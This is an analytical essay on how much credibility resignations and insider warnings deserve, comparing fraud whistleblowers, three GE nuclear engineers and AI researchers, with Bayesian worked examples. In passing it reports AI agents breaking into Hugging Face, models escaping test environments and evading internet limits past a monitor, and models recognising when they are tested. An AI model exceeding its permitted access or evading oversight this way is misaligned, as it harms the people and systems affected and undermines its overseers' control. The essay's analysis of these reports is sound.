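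Half of the auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost that client within about a year, compared with around 15% of auditors whose client's fraud came out some other way. When a whistleblowing auditor lost the client, the client ended the relationship in nine out of ten cases, so these cases provide almost no evidence about resignations in protest.

The study is often useful in arguments for protecting whistleblowers, but it doesn't measure how often they are right. Its sample includes only cases where there probably was a fraud, so it leaves out employees who accused an honest company. If another 27 employees were wrong in addition to the 27 who were right, an accusation would be correct half the time. If another 270 were wrong, it would be correct 9% of the time. The 216 cases would be the same either way. The studies of directors don't have this problem, because they begin with people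 who left and then look at what happened.

One piece of evidence on whistleblowers' accuracy comes from fraud against the US government. An employee who reports such fraud can receive 15% to 30% of the money the government recovers. These rewards are most often available in healthcare, where employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. In the three cases that had settled, the employees received an average of $46.7 million. Weak lawsuits made up a smaller share of the total in healthcare than elsewhere, although such large rewards might be expected to attract false accusations.

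Payment probably did little harm here because the government pays only if it wins money back, and it can check the accusation against invoices and medical records. A fund for former AI researchers could copy this for reports of a concealed accident or a falsified test. It couldn't do the same for a prediction that AI will escape human control, because it would have no way to check the prediction before it was too late to pay.

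### The General Electric engineers

The resignations of three nuclear engineers are a closer parallel to those in AI. On 2 February 1976, Gregory Minor, Richard Hubbard and Dale Bridenbaugh resigned from General Electric's nuclear division in San Jose, California. *Environment*, a Time report from that month, described them as middle managers who had spent most of their careers building and promoting nuclear power plants. They gave up well-paid jobs to campaign for a ballot measure that would restrict construction of new reactors in the state.

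Minor (1976) wrote in his resignation letter that nuclear reactors and nuclear weapons had become "a serious danger to the future of all life on this planet". He thought that reactors and the storage of their waste were unsafe, and that nobody could prevent major accidents or sabotage. He also feared that the spread of nuclear power would soon use up the world's uranium and force countries to run their reactors on plutonium, which can be used in bombs.

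The men had made up their minds in December and then waited. Time reported that James Burch, who belonged to the same organisation and led a citizens' group against nuclear power, helped them stage the announcement for maximum effect. This made it easy to see them more as campaigners than as engineers. But in the reply that Time reported, General Electric instead pointed out that hundreds of people in the industry were convinced that engineers could design safe reactors.

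This objection is fair, and it applies to AI too. Three alarmed people out of hundreds are roughly what we would expect if some engineers are always much more worried than their colleagues. The planning is a weaker reason for doubt, because someone who sincerely wants to stop a technology has good reason to resign when it will help most. It is harder to say how much the men sacrificed overall, because they went straight into campaigning and later founded a consulting firm together.

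Fifty years later, Minor's warnings have a mixed record. Serious accidents did happen, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. But almost any accident would confirm the claim that "we cannot prevent major accidents". Suppose that about 400 reactors ran for the 35 years between the resignations and Fukushima. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident every year, we would expect 14 accidents. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, we would expect one or two. Three accidents suggest a risk of about 1 in 5,000 a year for each reactor. An opponent of nuclear power could call that unacceptable and a supporter could call it small, and both could still accept Minor's prediction.

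The warning about uranium was wrong. Most reactors still run on uranium, and plutonium supplies only a small part of the industry's fuel. But Minor was describing what would happen if nuclear power kept spreading quickly, and construction slowed sharply in the following decades. No sabotage of a power reactor is known to have caused a major release of radiation, but that could still happen.

The dispute about waste remains open. The United States has no permanent store for its spent fuel, though the temporary stores haven't caused a disaster. California's voters rejected the ballot measure in June 1976. But according to *In Memoriam*, an obituary of Bridenbaugh by his allies at the Committee to Bridge the Gap, the campaign led to a state law, still in force, that bars new nuclear plants until someone solves the problem of high-level waste.

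Bridenbaugh had a more specific worry about the Mark I, a General Electric containment design he had helped to assess. The containment is meant to hold in radioactive material if a reactor's fuel melts. NBC Bay Area reported that he doubted the Mark I was strong enough to avoid rupturing, and that the engineers were concerned about what an earthquake might do to the reactor. Good Morning America's *Mark 1 Nuclear Reactor Design Caused GE Scientist To Quit In Protest* (2011) noted during the Fukushima accident that the plant had five Mark I reactors. Fuel melted in three of them, and radioactive material escaped.

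Time's *Fukushima Reactor Flaws Were Predicted* treated this as a vindication, which is partly right, because the containments did fail to hold everything in. But the main cause of the accident was a tsunami that cut off the power for cooling, and few containments of any design could have held for long without cooling. GE Hitachi, which had taken over General Electric's reactor business, replied that Bridenbaugh's concerns had received thorough attention. If engineers had strengthened the design since 1976, the reactors that failed differed somewhat from the ones he had criticised.

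We also remember the three men partly because reporters sought them out in 2011, when the Fukushima accident seemed to confirm one of their warnings. Engineers who resign over a bridge that never fails rarely get that attention, so a list of famous resignations will make people who resign look more accurate than they are.

### Reporting a fact and forecasting a danger

These cases involve different kinds of claim. An employee who says her company billed the government for treatment that never took place is reporting a fact she could see in the records. Minor's prediction about uranium depended on how many reactors the world would build and how much uranium miners would find, and a reactor engineer had no special knowledge of either.

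Bridenbaugh's doubts about the Mark I fall between the two. The containment already existed, but he was judging how it would behave in an accident that hadn't happened. Other engineers could test this judgement with calculations and experiments without waiting for a disaster. Apart from the general warning about accidents, his claim held up best of those the three men made. That is only one case, but it is sensible to trust a former insider's claims more the more directly they concern the equipment she worked on.

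AI researchers who resign usually make claims of the last two kinds. Chughtai's view that methods for aligning AI with what people want are still rudimentary resembles Bridenbaugh's, because researchers can try those methods on today's models. His statement that AI could kill everyone is a forecast about systems that nobody has built. Coxon's main complaint was also a forecast. He told Mills that a company under pressure to race will "have to cut corners" or skip steps in overseeing its models, but he didn't say that Anthropic had already done so.

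Company directors who resign rarely have to look as far ahead as people who resign over AI risk. They may have seen the accounts that the company will have to correct, and the trouble usually becomes public within about a year. There are also thousands of directors, so researchers can measure how often trouble occurs at companies where none resign. No similar rate can be calculated for advanced AI escaping control, because that has never happened on the scale people fear.

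Like the directors, though, AI insiders know things the public doesn't. Their departures might predict ordinary trouble for their companies, such as security failures, lawsuits or action by regulators, even if they predict extinction poorly. Someone could test this with the method used in the study of directors, but with only a few companies and about a dozen public resignations, the result would be very weak evidence. OpenAI lost nearly half of its AGI safety staff in 2024, and two years later its agents broke into Hugging Face, but Anthropic, which had seen almost no public resignations before 2026, also had models break out of test environments.

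### Which AI claims we can check

Some of what former AI researchers have said is specific enough to check now.

| Who | Claim | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | He would lose his OpenAI shares because he refused to sign the exit agreement | The threat was real, but he kept the shares |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024 | Largely supported by Goldman's reporting |
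| Jan Leike | Safety had taken second place to products at OpenAI | Partly a matter of judgement; OpenAI dissolved his team after he left |
| Alex Turner | Google's contract with the Pentagon sets no binding limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance | Google says it opposes such uses, which doesn't settle what the contract requires |
| Jacob Coxon | AI models recognise when researchers are testing them | Confirmed by examples that AI companies have published |
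| Jacob Coxon | Senior people at AI companies privately fear a catastrophe | Supported by colleagues who have since said so publicly |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic plans to start on self-improving AI as early as 2027 | Too early to tell |
| David Robinson | OpenAI's monitoring alerted staff to a model that got around its internet limits, but failed to stop it automatically | Only OpenAI's records could settle the details |

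The most clearly confirmed claim is that OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing employees' equity, which Altman himself admitted. Kokotajlo was wrong only in thinking that he had already lost his shares, and this is the closest any claim in the table comes to being refuted.

Coxon's remark about testing is also well supported, since Anthropic and OpenAI had both published examples by 2025. Outsiders don't have to rely on his word, so his resignation adds little to what careful readers already knew about testing.

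No important factual claim by a researcher who resigned appears to have been clearly disproved. This is mildly reassuring about their honesty, but they have made few such claims, and vague charges, such as that a company is reckless, are hard to disprove.

The claims that have held up are mostly about contracts, staff numbers and the behaviour of existing models. They are little help in judging predictions about superintelligence, just as Bridenbaugh's knowledge of reactor containments didn't help Minor predict the supply of uranium.

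Outside evaluators may soon be able to check Coxon's worry about cutting corners. If they gain access to Anthropic's records, they could see whether the company skips or shortens safety tests when a rival is about to release a model. His claim about self-improving AI gives a date, so it is one of the few predictions by a former insider that could clearly turn out to be wrong. If Anthropic begins that work in 2027, he will have been right about its plans, but people will still disagree about how dangerous the work is.

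## How audiences weigh sacrifice, and how they should

Hardly anyone who read Coxon's post could check what he wrote about AI, so most readers had to judge his credibility instead. Since at least the 1960s, psychologists have studied how people do this, and their experiments suggest that listeners quickly notice what a speaker stands to gain or lose.

### Speaking against one's interest

In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, people read a convicted criminal's opinions on law enforcement. According to a textbook chapter in Rozenberg Quarterly, he was very persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement and much less so when he argued for leniency. Readers could easily see why a criminal would want lenient courts, but the obvious reason for him to want strict ones was that he thought they were right.

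Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken looked more closely at what listeners infer in such cases, in an experiment that Wood (1978) describes in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*. Participants read about a small town in the American West whose main company was polluting a river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal and risk financial trouble, or change gradually and risk ruining the river permanently. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of the overhaul.

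Some participants learned that the lawyer had previously worked with environmental interests, and others that he had worked with industry. People who thought he was a former environmentalist considered him sincere, but they suspected that his past had distorted his view of the facts, which the researchers called a knowledge bias, and he persuaded them less. Other participants learned who was in the audience. If he was speaking to environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism, people suspected him of saying what his listeners wanted to hear, which the researchers called a reporting bias. He seemed less sincere and persuaded people less than when he gave the same speech to the company's workers.

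The participants separated sincerity from accuracy without being told to. Resigning from an AI company mostly deals with reporting bias, because the speaker no longer has a boss to please and may have no shares to protect, but it does nothing about knowledge bias. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, Coxon spent his young adulthood among London's "rationalists", an intellectual community that has long worried about AI. An audience like Wood's might discount his warning for that reason, however much he gave up. But he also trained AI models for a living for three years, which makes him similar to the former industry lawyer.

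Wood lists about ten earlier experiments in which speakers who defied expectations generally seemed more honest and changed more minds. The effect didn't always appear. In a 1968 study, a speaker who argued just as people expected lost a little credibility, but was as persuasive as a speaker they knew nothing about. Wood also reasons that surprise would help less when the speaker's position is very far from the listener's, because the listener might not accept that the facts could explain it. Someone who finds human extinction absurd may look for a hidden motive behind Coxon's sacrifice.

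People also tend to trust a message they think they have overheard, since the speaker doesn't seem to be trying to persuade them. A social psychology textbook from Macmillan notes that advertisers exploit this by paying writers to pose as delighted customers online, sometimes with deliberate typing errors. Coxon's report that senior people "express fear privately" gave the public something like an overheard remark. Critics who describe the warnings as marketing in effect suspect that someone staged the remark.

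### Acts that back up words

In 2009 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed that people learn whom to believe partly by watching what others do. In his standard example, someone who only says a wild mushroom is safe might be lying, but someone who eats one almost certainly believes it. Henrich called such acts credibility-enhancing displays. They require little sacrifice from a believer but would require a great deal from anyone else, and a resignation is informative under the same condition.

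Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues (2018), in *Credibility-Enhancing Displays Promote the Provision of Non-Normative Public Goods*, tested the idea with solar panels. Between 2012 and 2015, a campaign in 56 Connecticut towns offered residents panels at a group price, and a volunteer ambassador in each town encouraged neighbours to sign up. About a third of the ambassadors bought panels through the campaign themselves, and they recruited 38% more people than the others, or about 19 extra installations per town.

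Keen ambassadors might both buy panels and campaign harder, so the researchers also used a factor unrelated to keenness, whether the ambassador's roof was suitable for panels, and the advantage remained. They then ran three online experiments with about 1,800 people in total. In the first, 200 people read about an ambassador who had or hadn't bought panels, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to buy some. The average rating was 5.1 if he had and 4.0 if he hadn't. The effect size, which is the gap between the two groups relative to the usual spread of answers, was 0.75. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

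In the second experiment, 399 people also learned the ambassador's private opinion, which they had supposedly overheard. His purchase now had an effect of only 0.25, while the overheard opinion had an effect of 1.86. An ambassador who hadn't bought panels but privately believed in them scored 4.9, and one who had bought them but privately doubted them scored 2.5. People had evidently been using the purchase as a clue to his beliefs and no longer needed it once they had a better one. A third experiment, with 1,206 people, found an effect of 0.33 for other unusual habits, such as replacing a lawn or wearing a mask when ill.

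Readers who were already sure that Coxon meant what he wrote should therefore have cared little about his lost shares. In the mushroom example, if the person who eats the mushroom is still healthy the next day, we have learned something about the mushroom as well as about him, whereas a researcher who resigns and gives up shares hasn't tested anything about AI.

Other studies looked at speakers who don't live up to their own advice. Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016) describes surveys in which about 3,000 Americans read about a fictional climate researcher who told people to save energy. They found him much less credible if he used a lot himself. Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019), in *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, repeated the test with 3,646 people. The researcher now also recommended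 one of six government policies, and after his talk an audience member asked about his home energy use. In one version he had a modest house and a green electricity supplier, and in the other a large house with a high bill.

On a credibility scale from -1 to 1, the frugal researcher scored 0.51 and the wasteful one 0.07, close to the 0.55 and 0.00 of the first study. Wastefulness thus lowered the researcher's credibility by 22% of the scale's length. Support for his policy fell by only about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, or 5% of its length, and for renewable energy the fall was too small to distinguish from chance. This difference seems fairly sensible, because a scientist's heating bill isn't evidence of whether a carbon tax works. The credibility score also exaggerates the loss of trust, since one of its six questions was whether he followed his own advice.

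Rob Reich asked Coxon much the same question at Stanford, about the OpenAI shares. If audiences treat AI researchers like climate researchers, Coxon's answer will have damaged their opinion of him more than of his warning, and his later pledge should have repaired much of the damage. In a further survey of 1,772 people, Attari and colleagues found that a researcher who cut his energy use regained his credibility. Changing his light bulbs and thermostat settings helped about as much as moving to a smaller house and installing solar panels.

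This last result is a reason to be cautious about audiences' judgment, because they seemed to notice whether the researcher had made a sacrifice but not how large it was. An AI researcher who gave up a few thousand dollars of shares might therefore get nearly as much credit as one who gave up millions, even though an opportunist would also make the smaller sacrifice.

The participants in these online experiments were paid volunteers who read about fictional people and said straight away what they intended to do. Attari and colleagues' sample was younger and more liberal than the country as a whole, and they did not know how long the effects would last. None of the experiments was about AI, but such an experiment would be easy to run. Researchers could show everyone the same warning, vary whether the speaker had stayed, resigned at no cost or given up a fortune, and ask people how dangerous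 they think AI is as well as how much they trust the speaker.

### The reaction to Coxon

Coxon's thread had nearly 76 million views within hours, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. Mills put the figure at more than 115 million the next day, and about a week later it had passed 170 million, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*. For comparison with earlier resignations, Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reported 6.1 million views for Leike's similar post in 2024 and about 1 million in the first two days for Sharma's in February 2026.

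The size of the sacrifice can't explain much of this difference. Leike gave up joint leadership of a famous research team, and few of Coxon's first readers can have known that he had missed out on his Anthropic shares, because Mills didn't report it until the next day.

Lichtenberg thought the timing was more important. When Hinton left Google, ChatGPT was five months old and few people had any complaint about AI. Public opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026, and by September, 64% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that building them rapidly was not a good thing. Over the summer, there had also been a series of reports of AI agents escaping their makers' control. Coxon's warning reached people who were already annoyed with the industry and had recent reasons to fear its products.

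Lichtenberg also mentioned a less flattering explanation, which Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein called an availability cascade. A claim can come to seem plausible just because repetition has made it familiar. This can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views is no evidence that Coxon was more likely to be right than Sharma or Hinton.

It is also poor evidence that he changed people's minds. A few days after the post, the research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reported that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of it and 26% a moderate risk. For comparison, SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) described an October 2025 YouGov survey for Yahoo News in which 53% of 1,770 adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity.

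Comparing the two polls isn't a fair way to judge whether Coxon persuaded the public, because the pollsters asked different questions. Someone could add up all three groups in the later poll to claim that fear rose from 53% to 63%, or leave out the people who saw only a moderate risk to claim that it fell to 37%. The earlier poll shows that a majority of Americans claimed to hold this fear almost a year before most of them had heard of Coxon. People give up nothing by saying so to a pollster. In the same survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots said they found them at least somewhat helpful.

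Politicians also seem to have used Coxon's post to say what they already thought. Senator Ted Cruz said he had read the whole thread and found it "highly concerning", but added that it reminded him of Elon Musk telling him a year earlier that the chance of AI destroying humanity was 10 to 20%. Representative Ted Lieu called the post "exhibit number 739" in favour of a bill he already supported. The House of Representatives then began a seven-week recess, and Understanding AI considered any AI law unlikely to pass before the new year.

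Company leaders moved faster, and Amodei's essay followed within days. But Anthropic and OpenAI had already paused some of their training in August, so Coxon may have affected their public statements more than their actions.

Reactions in ordinary conversations were mixed. Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun* quotes a counsellor in Detroit who sent a clip of Coxon's CNN interview to her group chats. A few friends agreed with her, but others, she said, "think I'm the weird friend".

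Some critics attacked Coxon's independence, seeing his exit as part of a plot, helped by the effective altruism movement, to bring in regulation that would favour the biggest companies. Coxon said he decided to leave on his own and then took advice from friends and people in AI safety. Researchers at nonprofits, some of which have funders connected to effective altruism, quickly spread his message. That may help to explain why so many people saw it, but it doesn't show that someone else made the decision. Jensen Huang made a more careful criticism, accepting Coxon's sincerity but disputing his accuracy. He admired Coxon's courage, questioned his claims about the future and called predictions of armageddon irresponsible.

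Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that estimates of the chance of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire from past fires, and astronomers can use physics to calculate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth. But there are no past cases of extinction by AI to count, and no accepted theory from which to calculate the risk. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and nobody has a record of judging events like this correctly. On this view, people who forecast extinction have no special knowledge of it, even if they work at an AI company.

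Axios argued that people inside these companies see models the public hasn't seen, so "it seems reckless not to take them seriously". The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because seeing unreleased models helps insiders describe those models, but not necessarily estimate the chance of extinction.

Exactly what people predict also matters. Hindustan Times described the view that AI will lead to extinction as a fringe opinion among industry experts. Coxon wrote that AI "could" do so, and Hubinger put the chance at more than 10%. An expert could reject the view that it will happen and still agree with both of them.

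### How much a resignation should change our minds

An outsider can do better than follow the crowd by using the earlier model, in which the danger is either high or low and employees leave and speak out when their alarm passes a threshold. The inputs here are illustrative and are not measurements of the danger from AI.

In that model, a warning from a team of 20 was about 14 times as likely if the danger was high, which raised the outsider's probability of high danger from 20% to 78%. But the calculation assumed that only alarmed people issue warnings.

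The outsider should therefore ask whether this person would have left anyway. In an ordinary year, two people might leave a team of 20 for reasons unrelated to danger. If one in 40 such people would add a dramatic warning to their farewell, perhaps for the attention or to hurt a manager, there is a 5% chance of hearing a warning unrelated to danger, whether the danger is low or high. The probability of hearing some warning is then 7.5% if the danger is low and 40% if it is high. The likelihood ratio falls from 14 to about 5, so he should raise his estimate only to 57%.

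The net cost of leaving matters because it deters these people. If they had to give up a large sum to speak out, perhaps only one in 200 would bother, and the 5% would fall to 1%. If a warning cost them nothing or came with a reward, the 5% might rise to 20%.

| Chance of a warning made for other motives | Likelihood ratio | Estimate after a warning, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14 | 78% |
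| 1% | 10 | 72% |
| 5% | 5 | 57% |
| 20% | 2.2 | 36% |

The outsider also needs to know how many others could have left. One warning from a company of 1,000 raised his estimate only to 25%. That figure already assumes that nobody issues a warning for other motives, so proof of the speaker's sincerity can't raise it. A warning from a team of 20 where fakes are common (the last row of the table) is better evidence than a warning from a company of 1,000 that is known to be sincere.

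In a big company, a very large sacrifice can still show that the speaker's alarm was extreme. If all 1,000 employees would have to give up so much that only those with an alarm above 4 would leave, the likelihood ratio would be about 24, and the outsider should raise his estimate to 86%. But he will rarely know the threshold. If he thinks thresholds of 3 and 4 are equally likely, the ratio is 2.3 and his estimate should be 36%.

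The weight of a warning also depends on what the speaker knows that the outsider doesn't. If her alarm comes entirely from published research he has already read, her warning adds nothing. Likelihood ratios for independent pieces of evidence multiply, so if half of the evidence behind her warning is already public, a rough correction is to take the square root of the ratio. The ratio of 5 for the team of 20 would then fall to about 2.3, and the estimate from 57% to 37%.

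A warning's independence from earlier ones matters in a similar way. If people in two separate teams resign with warnings, and each warning has a ratio of 5, the outsider can multiply the ratios and should reach 88%. If the second person was only copying the first, the outsider should stay at 57%. Most real cases are somewhere in between.

These percentages are the chances that the danger is high, not that disaster is certain. Suppose high danger means a 10% chance of catastrophe, roughly Hubinger's figure, and low danger means 0.1%. An outsider who starts with a 20% chance of high danger then puts the overall chance of catastrophe at about 2%. The warning from the company of 1,000 raises this to less than 3%, and the warning from the team of 20, with the 5% allowance for other motives, raises it to about 6%. That may be more than enough to justify strict rules for AI companies, but it is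 far from a belief that we are all about to die.

### Four warnings compared

The table applies these questions to three people and to the July letter.

| | Hinton | Kokotajlo | Coxon | The July letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would they have left anyway? | Quite possibly, at 75 | Perhaps, but he didn't have to refuse the exit agreement | Probably not, as he had just moved to a new role | Signing didn't require leaving |
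| Net cost | Small | He risked most of his family's wealth | Substantial, but nobody outside knows the amount | Close to nothing for most signers |
| How many others could have done it? | A few equally eminent scientists | About 30 colleagues working on AGI safety | Thousands of staff at AI companies | Thousands of staff at AI companies |
| What did they know that we don't? | Few secrets, but he understood the technology unusually well | How OpenAI made decisions | How recent models behave, and what colleagues say privately | It varies from signer to signer |
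| Independence | High, as one of the first to leave and warn | Fairly high; he left before Leike | Moderate, after a summer of incidents that everyone had read about | Low, since everyone signed one text |

Hinton's resignation adds little to his warning, which is persuasive mainly because of who he is. An outsider could have decided long beforehand to listen to him and to Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared his Turing Award. Hinton and Bengio have both warned of catastrophe, and LeCun dismisses the idea. Suppose a scientist this secure has a 16% chance of speaking out if the danger is low and a 50% chance if it is high. The chance that exactly two of the three do so is then 6% if the danger is low and 38% if it is high, a ratio of about 6. That would raise the outsider's estimate of the probability that the danger is high from 20% to 60%, whether or not anyone had resigned. The true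 figure should be lower, because Hinton and Bengio have known each other for decades and rely on much of the same research.

Kokotajlo's case depends much more on cost. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that recruitment adds 1 to everyone's alarm, this time in a group of 30, and that the prospect of losing most of their wealth raises the threshold from 3 to 4. The two changes cancel out, and the ratio is about 13, or 10 if we allow a 1% chance of other motives. With that allowance, the outsider should go from 20% to about 72%, the largest change of the four. But Kokotajlo said he left because he had lost confidence in OpenAI, so the outsider should raise his estimate that OpenAI was behaving irresponsibly by more than his estimate that AI itself is dangerous.

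The public would have noticed a post like Coxon's from any of thousands of people, so his resignation should raise its estimate only slightly, to somewhere between 25% and 36% if we treat the group as 1,000 people and don't know the threshold. People who knew him should have raised their estimates more. Hindustan Times reported that his friends hadn't thought him especially likely to leave an AI job for ethical reasons. A friend who knew nobody else in the industry could correctly apply the ratio for one person chosen in advance, which is 17, and go from 20% to 81%.

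Coxon's sacrifice most strongly supports his claims about what he saw and heard. He rejects the label "whistleblower" because he believes he is repeating in public what researchers already discuss in private. If so, his most useful claim is that senior people are afraid, because it describes many insiders at once.

The July letter's signers gave up almost nothing, but so many people signed that a single unusually anxious employee can't explain it. How much the letter tells us depends on how many would have signed if the danger were low. Many might have, since their bosses signed too and the letter asked only for the ability to slow down. If the outsider thinks such a turnout is twice as likely when the danger is high as when it is low, he should raise his probability that the danger is high from 20% to 33%. The letter is better evidence than a lone resignation from a company of 1,000 as long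 as he thinks the turnout is more than 1.35 times as likely when the danger is high. That seems a modest requirement, though someone who thinks people sign whatever their colleagues sign could reasonably doubt that the letter meets it.

A statement from one person that requires no sacrifice can also outweigh a resignation if few people are in a position to make it. Suppose five people at the leading companies hold jobs like Hubinger's, and any of them would admit publicly, as he did, to having no plan for superintelligence once their alarm passed 2. This threshold is lower than the one for resigning because they keep their jobs. At least one of the five would speak 11% of the time if the danger is low and 58% if it is high, which again gives a ratio of about 5 and an estimate of 57%. If people who go into alignment start out more worried, by the same 1 point as before, the ratio falls to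 1.7 and the estimate to 30%, still slightly above the 25% for a sincere resignation from a company of 1,000.

Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, made another such statement the week Coxon resigned. Ghaffary reported in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* that he had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. Christiano said he now saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level.

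Christiano gave up nothing by saying this, and he was already known for worrying about AI, so listeners should allow for a knowledge bias. But he was criticising the organisation that had just appointed him, and he described a change in his view, which is more informative than a level of worry he has held for years. Turning down the seat in protest would have proved his sincerity, which few people doubted, and left OpenAI's board with one fewer critic.
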